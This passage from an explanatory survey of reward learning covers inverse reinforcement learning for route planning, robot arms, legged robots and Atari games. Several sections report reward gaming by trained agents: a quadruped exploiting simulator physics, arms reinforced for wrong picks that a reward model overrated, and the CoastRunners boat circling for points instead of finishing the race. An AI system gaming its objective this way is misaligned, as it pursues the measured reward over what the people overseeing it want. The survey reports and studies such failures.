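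The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on. Some of them were presumably just following the suggested route, in which case a match partly reflects similarity between two versions of Google Maps. If the earlier version avoided some street for no good reason, drivers who followed its suggestions would have avoided it too, and the new reward could penalize the street as if the drivers disliked it. Trips on which drivers ignored the suggestion, as at the Nottingham gate, are better evidence of what they prefer.

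A mismatch is just as hard to interpret, because the model used travel times estimated from past traffic. A driver who avoided a jam that morning therefore seems to have chosen a slow route for no reason. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) develops this point into a different theory of drivers' behaviour, in which every driver takes the best route by their own standards and the choices look random only because an observer can't see all the rewards. Maximum entropy IRL is a special case of this theory. On this view, many of the trips Google failed to match may have been good decisions for reasons missing from the data.

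A system that gives everybody the same route can't match every driver's choice. In the Pittsburgh survey, the most popular route would have matched at most 8 of the 21 students, or 38%. To improve on their result, Barnes and colleagues suggest learning personal rewards, which would require enough trips from each driver to distinguish a preference from a habit.

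## Robot arms: rewards learned from demonstrations and video

A robot arm that folds a shirt or plugs in a memory module has no equivalent of a route planner's map, which shows where every turn leads. Nobody can list all the shapes a shirt can take or predict exactly how two parts will slide against each other. Arms therefore often learn by trial and error, in a simulator or on the real machine, using a reward that somebody has to supply.

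The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, but an untrained robot almost never succeeds. As an invented example, suppose folding a shirt takes three steps and an untrained arm gets each step right one time in ten. It would complete one fold per thousand attempts on average, so it would have only a 9% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm to open a box using only a success signal. After an hour of training, it failed all 20 test attempts.

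Rewarding the intermediate steps means describing them, which is hard. Distance to the goal can be a poor measure of progress, because a peg resting on the rim of a hole is almost as close as one about to slide in. The reward also has to account for the order of steps, since an arm has to unscrew a light bulb before pulling it away. Camera images don't show the point of contact, which the gripper hides, or how firm the grasp is. Xu and colleagues add that an arm rewarded for being near its target may hover there forever instead of putting the object down.

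In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) tried to write a cost function for placing a plate in a dish rack. The robot moved fast and aggressively, and cracked a plate while learning. They learned the cost from demonstrations instead.

### Guided cost learning

The method extends maximum entropy IRL. In terms of cost rather than reward, the probability of a trajectory is exp(−cost)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues could calculate Z exactly for taxi routes, but this isn't possible for a robot arm because its positions and motor forces vary continuously and the physics of contact is unknown.

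Finn and colleagues also wanted to avoid designing features. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that computes the cost from measurements such as the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target. In their simulated tasks, the network had between 3,000 and 16,000 adjustable numbers. Training minimises

average cost of the demonstrations + log Z.

Reducing the first term makes the demonstrated movements cheap, and reducing the second makes the alternatives expensive. To estimate Z, the algorithm uses M sampled trajectories:

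Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−cost(τ)) / q(τ),

where q(τ) is the probability that the sampling procedure produces trajectory τ. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the procedure picks some trajectories more often than others. This technique is called *importance sampling*.

The choice of q makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arm has 1,000 possible movements, of which ten are good, with a cost of 1, and 990 are bad, with a cost of 8. The true Z is 10 × e⁻¹ + 990 × e⁻⁸, or 4.01. Here are some estimates from 20 samples:

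| How the samples are drawn | Movements drawn | Estimate of Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All movements equally likely | 20 bad (82% of the time) | 0.34 |
| All movements equally likely | 1 good, 19 bad | 18.7 |
| Half the probability on good movements | 10 good, 10 bad | 4.01 |
| Half the probability on good movements | 8 good, 12 bad | 3.3 |

The best sampler would draw each movement with probability exp(−cost)/Z. Every term in the average would then equal Z, and a single sample would be enough. But nobody knows the cost in advance, so Finn and colleagues improve the sampler and the cost together:

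1. Run the current policy on the robot and record a few attempts.
2. Update the cost network, using the demonstrations and every attempt so far.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new cost, then return to step 1.

For step 3, the algorithm uses the recorded attempts to fit a linear model of the arm's motion at each moment. It also limits how much the policy can change in one round, because the model is accurate only near movements the robot has tried.

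The loop also corrects errors in the cost. If the network gives a low cost to an odd movement that no one demonstrated, the policy shifts towards it and the robot performs it. The next update raises that movement's cost. The adversarial training used for legged robots works in a similar way.

A network this flexible can fit a few dozen demonstrations in countless ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. Writing c_t for the cost at step t, they are the sums over a trajectory of

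[(c_{t+1} − c_t) − (c_t − c_{t−1})]² and [max(0, c_t − c_{t−1} − 1)]².

The first penalty discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls. The second applies only to demonstrations, and penalises any step on which the cost rises by more than 1, to make the cost fall as the person gets closer to the goal. Without the first penalty, a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The second helped in three of four tests.

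### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times, moving one of the robot's arms by hand. In one task, the robot had to put a plate into the correct slot of a rack without breaking it. In the other, it had to pour 15 almonds from one cup into another, which it could locate only through its camera. The score was the share of almonds that ended up in the second cup.

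The baseline was relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that also estimates Z from samples but does not improve the sampler as it learns.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy trained on the finished cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, simpler cost without hidden layers | 0% | 0% | – |

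The robot needed 90 attempts for the plate, and 75 for one position of the almond cup and 130 for another, a modest amount of practice for tasks with unknown physics.

The results in the last column are less encouraging. The finished cost for the plate carried over to new slots, as a learned reward should. The one for the almonds was much less reliable at new cup positions, and the robot did better if it learned the cost again while practising there. Finn and colleagues say that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. Used this way, the cost helps the robot imitate the demonstrator in one setting, and every new setting requires more practice on the robot.

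The researchers still chose the measurements, fixed the penalty on motor force and added the two smoothness assumptions by hand. They tried learning a cost directly from camera pixels, but too many different costs fitted the demonstrations.

### Scoring a video against an instruction

By 2026, many researchers were training a single reward model on recordings of many robots and reusing it for new tasks. They usually started from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. The reward model takes a video and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out" and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed.

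Examples of failure are hard to find because most public robot recordings show successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures out of successes by cutting videos short, or by keeping the whole video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot scores 5 out of 5 for that instruction, but it gets only partial marks if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and 1 if it is to clean the pot. Another model wrote the new instructions and checked the scores. Together with real failures that people had scored, this gave about 45,000 training examples.

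The test used 2,831 other examples, with scores checked by people and task descriptions that did not appear in training. The larger of two RoboReward models was off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. Without the invented failures, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

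Lee and colleagues then used the scores as rewards for a real arm on two tasks not included in training. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

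The learned reward worked almost as well as the human judge, at least for the drawer, where the difference was two attempts out of 20. But the arm already had a policy, and the training algorithm steered it by choosing the random noise that the policy turns into movements, so the reward only had to bring out behaviour that the policy could nearly produce already.

### Learning from comparisons

RoboReward gives one score to a finished attempt, whereas *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that scores every frame. Each frame of a successful demonstration is labeled with the fraction of the video that has passed, so frame t of a video with T frames has progress t/T. Like the second penalty in guided cost learning, this assumes that a demonstration gets steadily closer to its goal. That assumption can be badly wrong. If a person takes eight seconds to pick up a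 peg and two to insert it, the task is labeled 80% complete before the hard part begins.

Time labels make no sense for failed attempts, so Liang and colleagues also trained the model to predict which of two videos shows the task done better. They paired successes with failures, videos of the right task with videos of a different one, and normal videos with copies that run partly backwards. Nobody had to score the failures, and they could use more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

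They tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions, and measured how well its final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, Robometer scored 0.64 and the better of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50. If there are no ties, these scores correspond to ordering 82% and 75% of pairs correctly.

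A version trained only on progress shows why the comparisons were needed. Its scores on successful videos correlated closely with time (0.93), but its ranking score was only 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the ranking score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the correlation with time hardly changed. A model can therefore track successful demonstrations well and still be poor at recognising failure, which matters because most of a learning robot's attempts fail.

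On a real arm, training with Robometer for up to 45 minutes raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because its designers trained it to score finished attempts, but Liang and colleagues used it to score attempts in progress and decide when to stop them.

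Another model, Robo-Dopamine, compares pairs of frames to judge whether the robot has moved closer to completing its task or further away. According to Liang and colleagues, it was designed to use a picture of the goal and one demonstration of each new task. SARM divides a long task into stages and predicts progress through them, which requires stage labels. Xu and colleagues report that it used more than 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks like folding T-shirts.

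Guided cost learning is IRL in the strict sense. It searches for a cost that makes the demonstrations more probable than the alternatives, and it needs a policy to find those alternatives. RoboReward, Robometer, Robo-Dopamine and SARM are supervised progress predictors, which learn to reproduce labels in their training data, such as a person's score or a frame's position in a video. Researchers can train them on a million recordings because the training doesn't require finding the best behaviour for each candidate reward. But these models lack the correction built into guided cost learning, so if a robot later finds a movement that a fixed model overrates, no update lowers that movement's score.

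### How robots exploit a learned reward

A policy learns to repeat whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arm picks up the right object in 20% of attempts and the wrong one in 40%, and that the reward model gives full marks to every right pick and half of the wrong ones. The model is wrong about only one attempt in five, but half of the attempts with full marks are wrong picks, so training reinforces the mistake as much as the correct behaviour. Random scoring errors tend to average out over many attempts, while consistent ones get worse because training steers the policy towards the behaviour they reward.

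Liang and colleagues saw this when they used RoboReward on their real arm. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The system then treated the task as finished and ended the attempt, which reinforced the error.

Robometer has the same weakness on other tasks. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested progress models on assembly tasks, including one with a memory socket about 1 mm wide. Robometer recognised all 30 successful attempts but only 6 of 30 failures. Robo-Dopamine recognised 29 successes and 8 failures, and SARM recognised 26 successes and 14 failures. In their own paper, Liang and colleagues had found Robometer fairly good at detecting failures in tasks such as moving a banana or pouring pebbles. A dropped banana is easier to spot than a memory module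 that is not quite in its socket, which looks almost the same as one that is fully inserted.

These results come from a paper proposing a competing method, and Li and colleagues trained each model on different data, using the kind it was designed for. Still, a robot gains little by finishing a task if it is trained with a reward that scores most failures as successes.

### Rewarding only confident progress

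Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, try to withhold the reward when the model is unsure. Their system needs one successful demonstration of the task. A small network, trained on ordinary videos with no robot data, judges how similar two short clips are. As the robot works, the system compares its latest movements with every clip of the demonstration and finds the best match. It then applies a simple rule:

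- If the match is close enough and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier confident match, the reward is 1.
- Otherwise, the reward is 0 and the recorded progress stays the same.

The similarity threshold comes from comparing the demonstration with itself. If the robot crumples a shirt into a shape that vaguely resembles a finished fold, the best match may be near the end of the demonstration, but the robot gets no reward if the similarity is below the threshold. It also can't collect rewards by standing still in a promising position or by repeating a step.

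Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, giving each model's reward only for new progress. The failed attempt received 50% as much reward as the successful one with RARM, 84% with Robo-Dopamine and 88% with Robometer. When they removed RARM's confidence threshold, the failed attempt received 89% *more* than the successful one. This is a single pair of attempts, but removing the threshold also slowed learning in two simulated tasks. Making the threshold too strict slowed learning too, because the robot then missed rewards for real progress.

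They also trained a real two-armed robot with different rewards. The table shows successes in 30 test attempts after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

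RARM helped most with folding, where the success signal was rarely available. When the robot passed an object between its arms, Robometer's reward was much worse than the success signal alone. A detailed but unreliable reward can therefore be worse than a rare but correct one. RARM also received more help than Robometer, since it had one demonstration of each task to compare against and Robometer had none.

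Under this rule, recorded progress never falls, so a robot that folds a sleeve and pulls it out again keeps the reward it has earned. Tasks with repeated movements, such as turning a screw, are hard to match to the demonstration because the same view appears at several points in it. A robot that finds a different but equally good way to fold the shirt may also earn little reward.

### Rewards from touch

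A threshold can't recover information that the camera never recorded, so *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trains a progress model on touch alone. Sensors on a gripper's two fingers measure how their surfaces deform, and the model predicts progress from the sequence of measurements. Step t of a successful attempt lasting T steps is labeled t/T, and every step of a failed attempt is labeled 0. Rewound copies of the successful attempts provide further examples.

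In one successful simulated gear assembly, a reward based on video rose quickly and then levelled off when the gripper reached the right place, while the touch reward kept rising until the gear was in position. Adding the touch reward to a hand-written reward for reaching, lifting and moving objects raised success at threading a nut from 34% to 56%. Wu and colleagues also tried a hand-written touch reward, given whenever the robot was gripping the nut. It worked less well because it did not distinguish good movements from bad ones after the grasp.

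For a real arm, researchers trained the touch model on 40 successful and 40 failed attempts, then used it to score a fixed set of recordings made at other positions. A policy trained on these recordings picked up a cube in 97% of attempts, compared with 37% when the only reward was a person's success label. For inserting a peg, the gain was only 10 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues divide all the touch measurements in a sequence by the largest one so that their model works with different objects. As a result, the touch reward can't distinguish between two pushes with the same pattern, even if one is twice as hard. That may not matter for a cube, but it would for a plate, which could break.

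### Protecting the original goal

Xu and colleagues use the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, which leave the best policy unchanged. From five demonstrations, their system learns a short program that estimates progress from tracked points on the gripper, the object and the target. A language model proposes the program and an optimiser tunes its numbers. The system then adds the change in estimated progress to the success signal as a bonus.

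With plain potential-based bonuses, an arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment earns about the same total as an arm that never moved, because the penalty for dropping the object cancels the bonuses for lifting it. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second bonus based on the highest level of progress so far, which a later mistake does not erase. Because the system treats this record as part of the state, they can prove that the best policy stays the same.

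After 20 minutes of training with this reward, a real arm opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 attempts at each. With ReWiND, an earlier video-based reward model, it opened the box 8 times and inserted the peg 5 times. Unscrewing a bulb was harder. After an hour of training, the arm succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts with the new reward, and in none with ReWiND or the success signal alone. The same reward also trained the arm to open two boxes that differed in colour, texture and size, with 18 and 17 successes out of 20.

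The short program was important for recognising failures. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with a neural network, the estimates followed time on successful videos even more closely, but the score for ranking good and bad attempts fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Robometer on progress alone.

On the real arm, a trained classifier provided the success signal, and the shaping does not correct its mistakes. If the classifier labels a half-inserted peg a success, the best policy under the shaped reward may leave the peg there.

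Li and colleagues use a graph instead of a reward model. They link similar-looking moments from recorded attempts and count the fewest steps from each moment to a success. They then use behavioural cloning, copying only the actions that shorten the remaining path, including those from failed attempts. After a few rounds of practice and human correction, the success rate reached 91%, higher than with a method that weighted the actions using a SARM-style reward model. However, the graph covers only situations close to the recordings, and the shortest path may involve pressing too hard because the step count ignores force.

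## Legged robots: motion recordings in place of long reward formulas

A walking robot's goal is easier to measure than a robot arm's. An operator commands a speed and a direction, and the reward compares them with the robot's actual movement. It is harder to write a reward for how the legs should move, because countless leg movements give the same speed and many of them would wreck the robot.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a reward only for following commands. It moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, exploiting errors in the simulator's physics. On average it matched the commanded speeds more closely than the robots in the study that moved less violently, but the researchers considered its movements too violent to try on a real robot.

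### A walking reward, term by term

To prevent such behaviour, engineers add penalties. This is a reward that Rudin and colleagues wrote for four-legged robots, as Escontrela and colleagues list it:

| What the term measures | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Match with the commanded velocity | 1.0 |
| Match with the commanded turning rate | 0.5 |
| Time that each foot spends in the air | 1.0 |
| Up-and-down speed of the body, squared | −2 |
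| Rolling and pitching speed of the body | −0.05 |
| Tilt of the body | −0.01 |
| Motor torque | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 |
| Change in the policy's commands from one step to the next | −0.01 |
| Contacts on any part of the body except the feet | −1 |
| Large contact forces on the feet | −1 |
| Joints beyond their lower or upper limits (two terms) | −10 each |
| Torque beyond the motors' limits | −0.0002 |
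| Early end of the run | −0.5 |

The first two terms describe the task. Each is the exponential of minus the error, so before weighting, a perfect match earns 1 and an error of 0.5 metres per second earns 0.61. The other 13 terms describe how to move. Their weights differ by a factor of up to 40 million, partly because the quantities have different units. Other systems use different terms. The reward in *FT-WBC* (2026), for example, also depends on how high a swinging foot clears the ground and whether a planted foot slips. According to the review *Learning-based legged locomotion* (2024), there are no general rules for choosing the terms.

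van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, found out what several terms are for by starting with very few. They were training a controller for Digit, a humanoid robot. With terms only for the commanded velocity and orientation, it learned to hop on both feet. The most reliable cure was a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground at some moment in the last 0.2 seconds.

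The robot then walked in simulation, but it tended to take too many quick steps. Each time a foot landed, the researchers added to the reward the number of seconds it had been in the air minus 0.4. A step of 0.3 seconds lowers the reward by 0.1, and a step of 0.5 seconds raises it by 0.1. They also added a term for arm position, partly to stop the arms from hitting the body.

It is hard to write a reward for standing still. A reward for keeping both feet on the ground would penalise a robot for taking a step, which it may need to do to avoid falling after someone pushes it. Van Marum and colleagues therefore gave no reward for foot contact during standing, and relied on most of the other terms being higher when the robot stands still.

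Their finished reward was meant to constrain the robot as little as possible, but it still had about a dozen terms. After the researchers retrained the controller with more realistic pushes, Digit stayed upright through every push in their tests, including 258 newtons for half a second. But an earlier controller trained with the same reward stomped, and it used more energy per metre than the manufacturer's own controller. The researchers planned to emphasize gentle footfalls more in the next version.

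### Rewarding movement that looks recorded

Recordings of people and animals already contain gentle footfalls and sensible steps. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a way to turn such demonstrations into a reward without a list of features. Their method, known as GAIL, trains a policy together with a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the demonstrations rather than from the policy. It repeats three steps:

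1. Run the policy and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator to raise log D on the demonstrations and log(1 − D) on the policy's behaviour.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D) as the reward.

The policy therefore earns more for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for a demonstration. A perfect discriminator's estimate for any kind of behaviour would be

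D = share in demonstrations / (share in demonstrations + share in policy's behaviour).

Imagine a dog that takes long strides 80% of the time and short ones 20% of the time. The rewards depend on what the robot currently does:

| Robot's share of long strides | Reward for a long stride | Reward for a short stride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 1.61 |

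Whether the robot uses a stride too often or too rarely, the reward pushes it towards the dog's proportions. Once the robot matches them, D is 0.5 for everything and both strides earn the same reward. The final discriminator is therefore useless as a reward for training another robot.

Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it amounts to finding a policy whose states and actions are distributed like the expert's. The limits placed on the reward determine which differences between the two distributions matter. For example, if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, the policy only has to match the expert's feature totals. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, compares the distributions directly, so it avoids solving a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward.

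They tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, using demonstrations from expert policies trained on a known reward. On a humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task. GAIL also needed about as much simulator practice as the expert had, which would be a serious drawback on a real robot.

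### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still be useful after training. They gave the discriminator a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The program can compute this probability, so the discriminator has to learn only f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The first part is the learned reward, and the second encourages the policy to vary its actions, as in maximum entropy IRL.

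When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but f varies. The equation gives exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. For the imaginary dog, f would be log 0.8 for a long stride and log 0.2 for a short one.

Unfortunately, this is the extreme case of reward ambiguity that Rawat and Rust describe, in which the reward only restates what the expert did. A robot with shorter legs would still get a higher reward for long strides, even if short ones suited it better. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

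f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms with h have the form of the potential-based bonus of Ng and colleagues, and g depends only on the current state. In the ideal case, h represents how useful a state is for reaching later rewards, and g represents the reward for being in that state. After training, an engineer discards h and trains a new policy on g.

This is meant to keep working when the dynamics change, so that actions lead to different places, as on the icy road in the lorry example. A reward for being in a position, rather than for taking an action, still applies, and the new policy can learn which actions now lead there. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has only one possible outcome, and the states are sufficiently connected.

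In one test, the program learned a reward in a maze with an opening on the left, then had to reach the same goal through an opening on the right. It did so consistently only when the reward depended only on the state. When the reward also depended on actions, the program went back towards the old opening.

In the other test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. This policy scored 130, against 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the original GAIL policy. A version that evaluated whole trajectories, as guided cost learning does, failed both tests.

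The guarantee requires a reward that depends only on the state, and such a reward cannot directly penalise actions. Several terms in the walking reward do penalise them, including those for torque and abrupt commands. When Fu and colleagues tested plain imitation on a simulated running cheetah, it scored 892 with the state-only reward and 1,840 with one that could depend on actions.

### A written task and a learned style

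Legged robotics mostly adopted a different adversarial method, which makes no attempt to recover a reward that works on other bodies. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, developed it to animate simulated characters. The name stands for adversarial motion priors. The reward has two parts:

reward = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × style reward.

People still write the task reward, such as one for walking in a given direction at a given speed or for hitting a target. Only the style reward comes from recordings. In the animation tasks, the two rewards each had a weight of 0.5.

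The discriminator compares pairs of successive states instead of states and actions, because a motion recording shows a person's pose but not the forces in their muscles. Researchers train it to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the character's own. The style reward is then

max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²),

which is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0 and 0 when D = −1. This form avoids a problem with the usual discriminator, which can become so certain that its output hardly changes and gives the policy nothing to learn from. Peng and colleagues also penalised the discriminator for responding sharply to small changes in recorded motion. Without this penalty, training was unstable and the movements had visible faults.

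The researchers still had to choose what the discriminator measures, such as joint angles and the positions of the hands and feet. When they left out joint speeds, a character that should have been rolling learned to hold one pose on the ground.

The largest collection contained 434 seconds of walking, jogging and running by eight people. A character trained on it learned to walk at about 1 metre per second, jog at about 2.5 and run at about 4.5, although nobody labelled the clips or told it when to switch gaits. A character trained only on walking clips could not reach the higher speeds. Another character, trained on clips that each showed only walking or only punching, learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

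The alternative, *motion tracking*, compares the character at every step with one moment of one recording. It reproduced single clips more accurately than AMP, with a smaller average error for 18 of 20 movements. For a walk, the average error was 1.8 centimetres with tracking and 3.0 with AMP. AMP also failed to learn a front flip, and the character shuffled forwards instead. With a varied collection of recordings, AMP may imitate only a few of the movements.

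### Four and a half seconds of a German Shepherd

Escontrela and colleagues applied AMP, a method from animation, to a real four-legged robot, the A1. They used 4.5 seconds of recorded motion from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, which they converted to fit the robot's body. The task reward measured only how closely the robot matched the commanded velocity and turning rate. It was weighted 0.35, and the learned style reward was weighted 0.65.

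They compared this with Rudin and colleagues' reward, which uses 13 hand-written terms instead of the recording. The table gives average speeds in metres per second and the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A lower cost of transport is better.

| Commanded speed | Speed, AMP | Speed, hand-written | Cost, AMP | Cost, hand-written | Cost, commands only |
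| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The AMP robot was always slightly too slow and the other slightly too fast, each by about 0.06 metres per second on average. AMP used between 21% and 32% less energy. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the saving to the dog's gaits, which evolution has made efficient. The real robot changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, much as an animal would.

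The energy figures come from simulation and a comparison with a single hand-written reward. That reward has a very small torque penalty, so other weights might have narrowed the energy gap. The stronger result is that a few seconds of data were enough to train a policy that worked on the real robot, followed commands at speeds missing from the recording and steered through sharp turns.

### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

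Tracking is now the main way to teach humanoids a wide range of human movements. *ω-0* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, calls it "a standard paradigm". People write most of a tracking reward by hand, choosing which errors in pose and speed to penalise and by how much. The recording supplies the target, as the pilot's flights did for the Stanford helicopter.

The method works well with very large collections of recordings because one policy can take any of them as its target. *SONIC* (2025), a tracking system for humanoids, released part of its data, comprising 142,220 recorded movements by 522 people. *ω-0* also describes a tracker that can follow movements that were not in its training data.

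Adversarial training has a reputation for being unstable. *APEX* (2025) calls this instability a fundamental limitation. In the tests of *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for motion imitation, AMP followed recordings poorly, though it can still capture their general character. An approach's popularity is weak evidence that it works better, however, because engineers often choose between feature-based and adversarial methods by precedent or anecdote, as *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) observes.

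AMP remains common for walking and running, where the robot has to obey commands and recover from pushes rather than reproduce a clip. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that AMP was the strongest existing method they tested. They then had the discriminator compare forces, momentum and foot contacts instead of poses. With that change, the humanoid withstood pushes about 17% stronger and recovered in roughly half the time.

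AMP has not always replaced the long formula. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Booster Lab*, 2026) used it on the Booster T1 humanoid, which ran at up to 2 metres per second and kept its balance when a falling 10 kg ball struck it. Their reward still had 19 hand-written terms besides the learned style reward. Three were for following commands, with a weight of 3 each. The other 16 were penalties, including 200 for a run that ended early, 20 for joints beyond their limits, and smaller ones for torque, sliding feet and feet too close together. They did not report what happens without these penalties, so some may be unnecessary.

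Human recordings also need converting before a robot can use them, because the robot's proportions and joints are different. In the converted motion, the feet may slide or sink into the floor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *PDM* that a discriminator can then recognise the recordings by these faults. Since the robot can't reproduce the faults, the discriminator can always distinguish its motion from the recordings, however well it walks, and the style reward stops being informative.

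Tracking can help with this. Chen and colleagues trained a policy to track the converted recordings in simulation, then used the resulting movements, which obey the simulator's physics, as data for AMP. Zhang and colleagues trained a task policy alongside a tracking policy that is used only in training, with a discriminator that compares the two. In their tests, the task policy walked in the desired style on a real robot, climbed obstacles and did a flip on command. Engineers still have to decide how strongly to reward the resemblance between the two policies. Zhang and colleagues warn that if this reward is too strong, the policies can end up moving alike but failing at both tracking and the task.

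## Atari games: learning a reward without seeing the score

Researchers who infer a reward from behaviour usually can't check it, because nobody has the true one. Video games such as Atari's are an exception because they keep a score. An experimenter can hide the score from a program during training, have it learn a reward from people or recorded play, and then measure how many points the resulting policy earns. The score can also stand in for a human judge, which makes it practical to run many experiments.

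Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, blacked out the score on the screen so that the network could not infer the reward from it. Like Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they also hid the signals that the player had lost a life or that the game was over. Those signals reveal part of the task, since a program that is told when a game ends can learn to keep it going without any other information about the goal.

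### A high score without finishing the race

The score may also be the wrong goal. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, most people try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when its researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

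DeepMind (2020) explains this as reward shaping gone wrong. A boat usually hits targets as it races, but the points for hitting them lack the potential-based form of Ng and colleagues' bonuses, which sum to zero around a loop, so every lap of the lagoon earns more points. OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to complete the course, or having people evaluate some of the boat's runs.

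Calling an Atari score the "true" reward is therefore the experimenter's choice. It makes methods easy to compare, but a person watching the game may want something other than a high score from the player.

### Adversarial IRL on video games

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) took the adversarial IRL method that Fu and colleagues had tested on simulated robots and tried it on Atari games. By then, reinforcement learning with the real score beat humans at 70% of Atari games, but no IRL algorithm had reached human level on any of them.

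Games are harder for IRL in several ways. The program receives the last four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, so a state has 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid. The reward is often discontinuous, since a shot that touches its target scores but one that misses by a pixel earns nothing. Experts may also solve the same problem in opposite ways. If some dodge an obstacle to the left and others to the right, a crude reward learner gives both directions about the same reward everywhere, and the resulting policy may switch back and forth between them and crash.

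The method never did better than random play on Atari when it was changed only enough to handle images. Tucker and colleagues traced the instability to two main causes. The first is that the discriminator overfits. It was trained on only 1,024 steps of the policy's latest play at a time, with an equal number from the expert. With so few examples and so many pixels, it can memorise the expert's recordings instead of learning what makes the play good. It then rejects all of the policy's play, even when it improves, so the policy gets no useful reward. The researchers confirmed the overfitting by testing the discriminator on new games by the same expert, which it too often classified as not the expert's.

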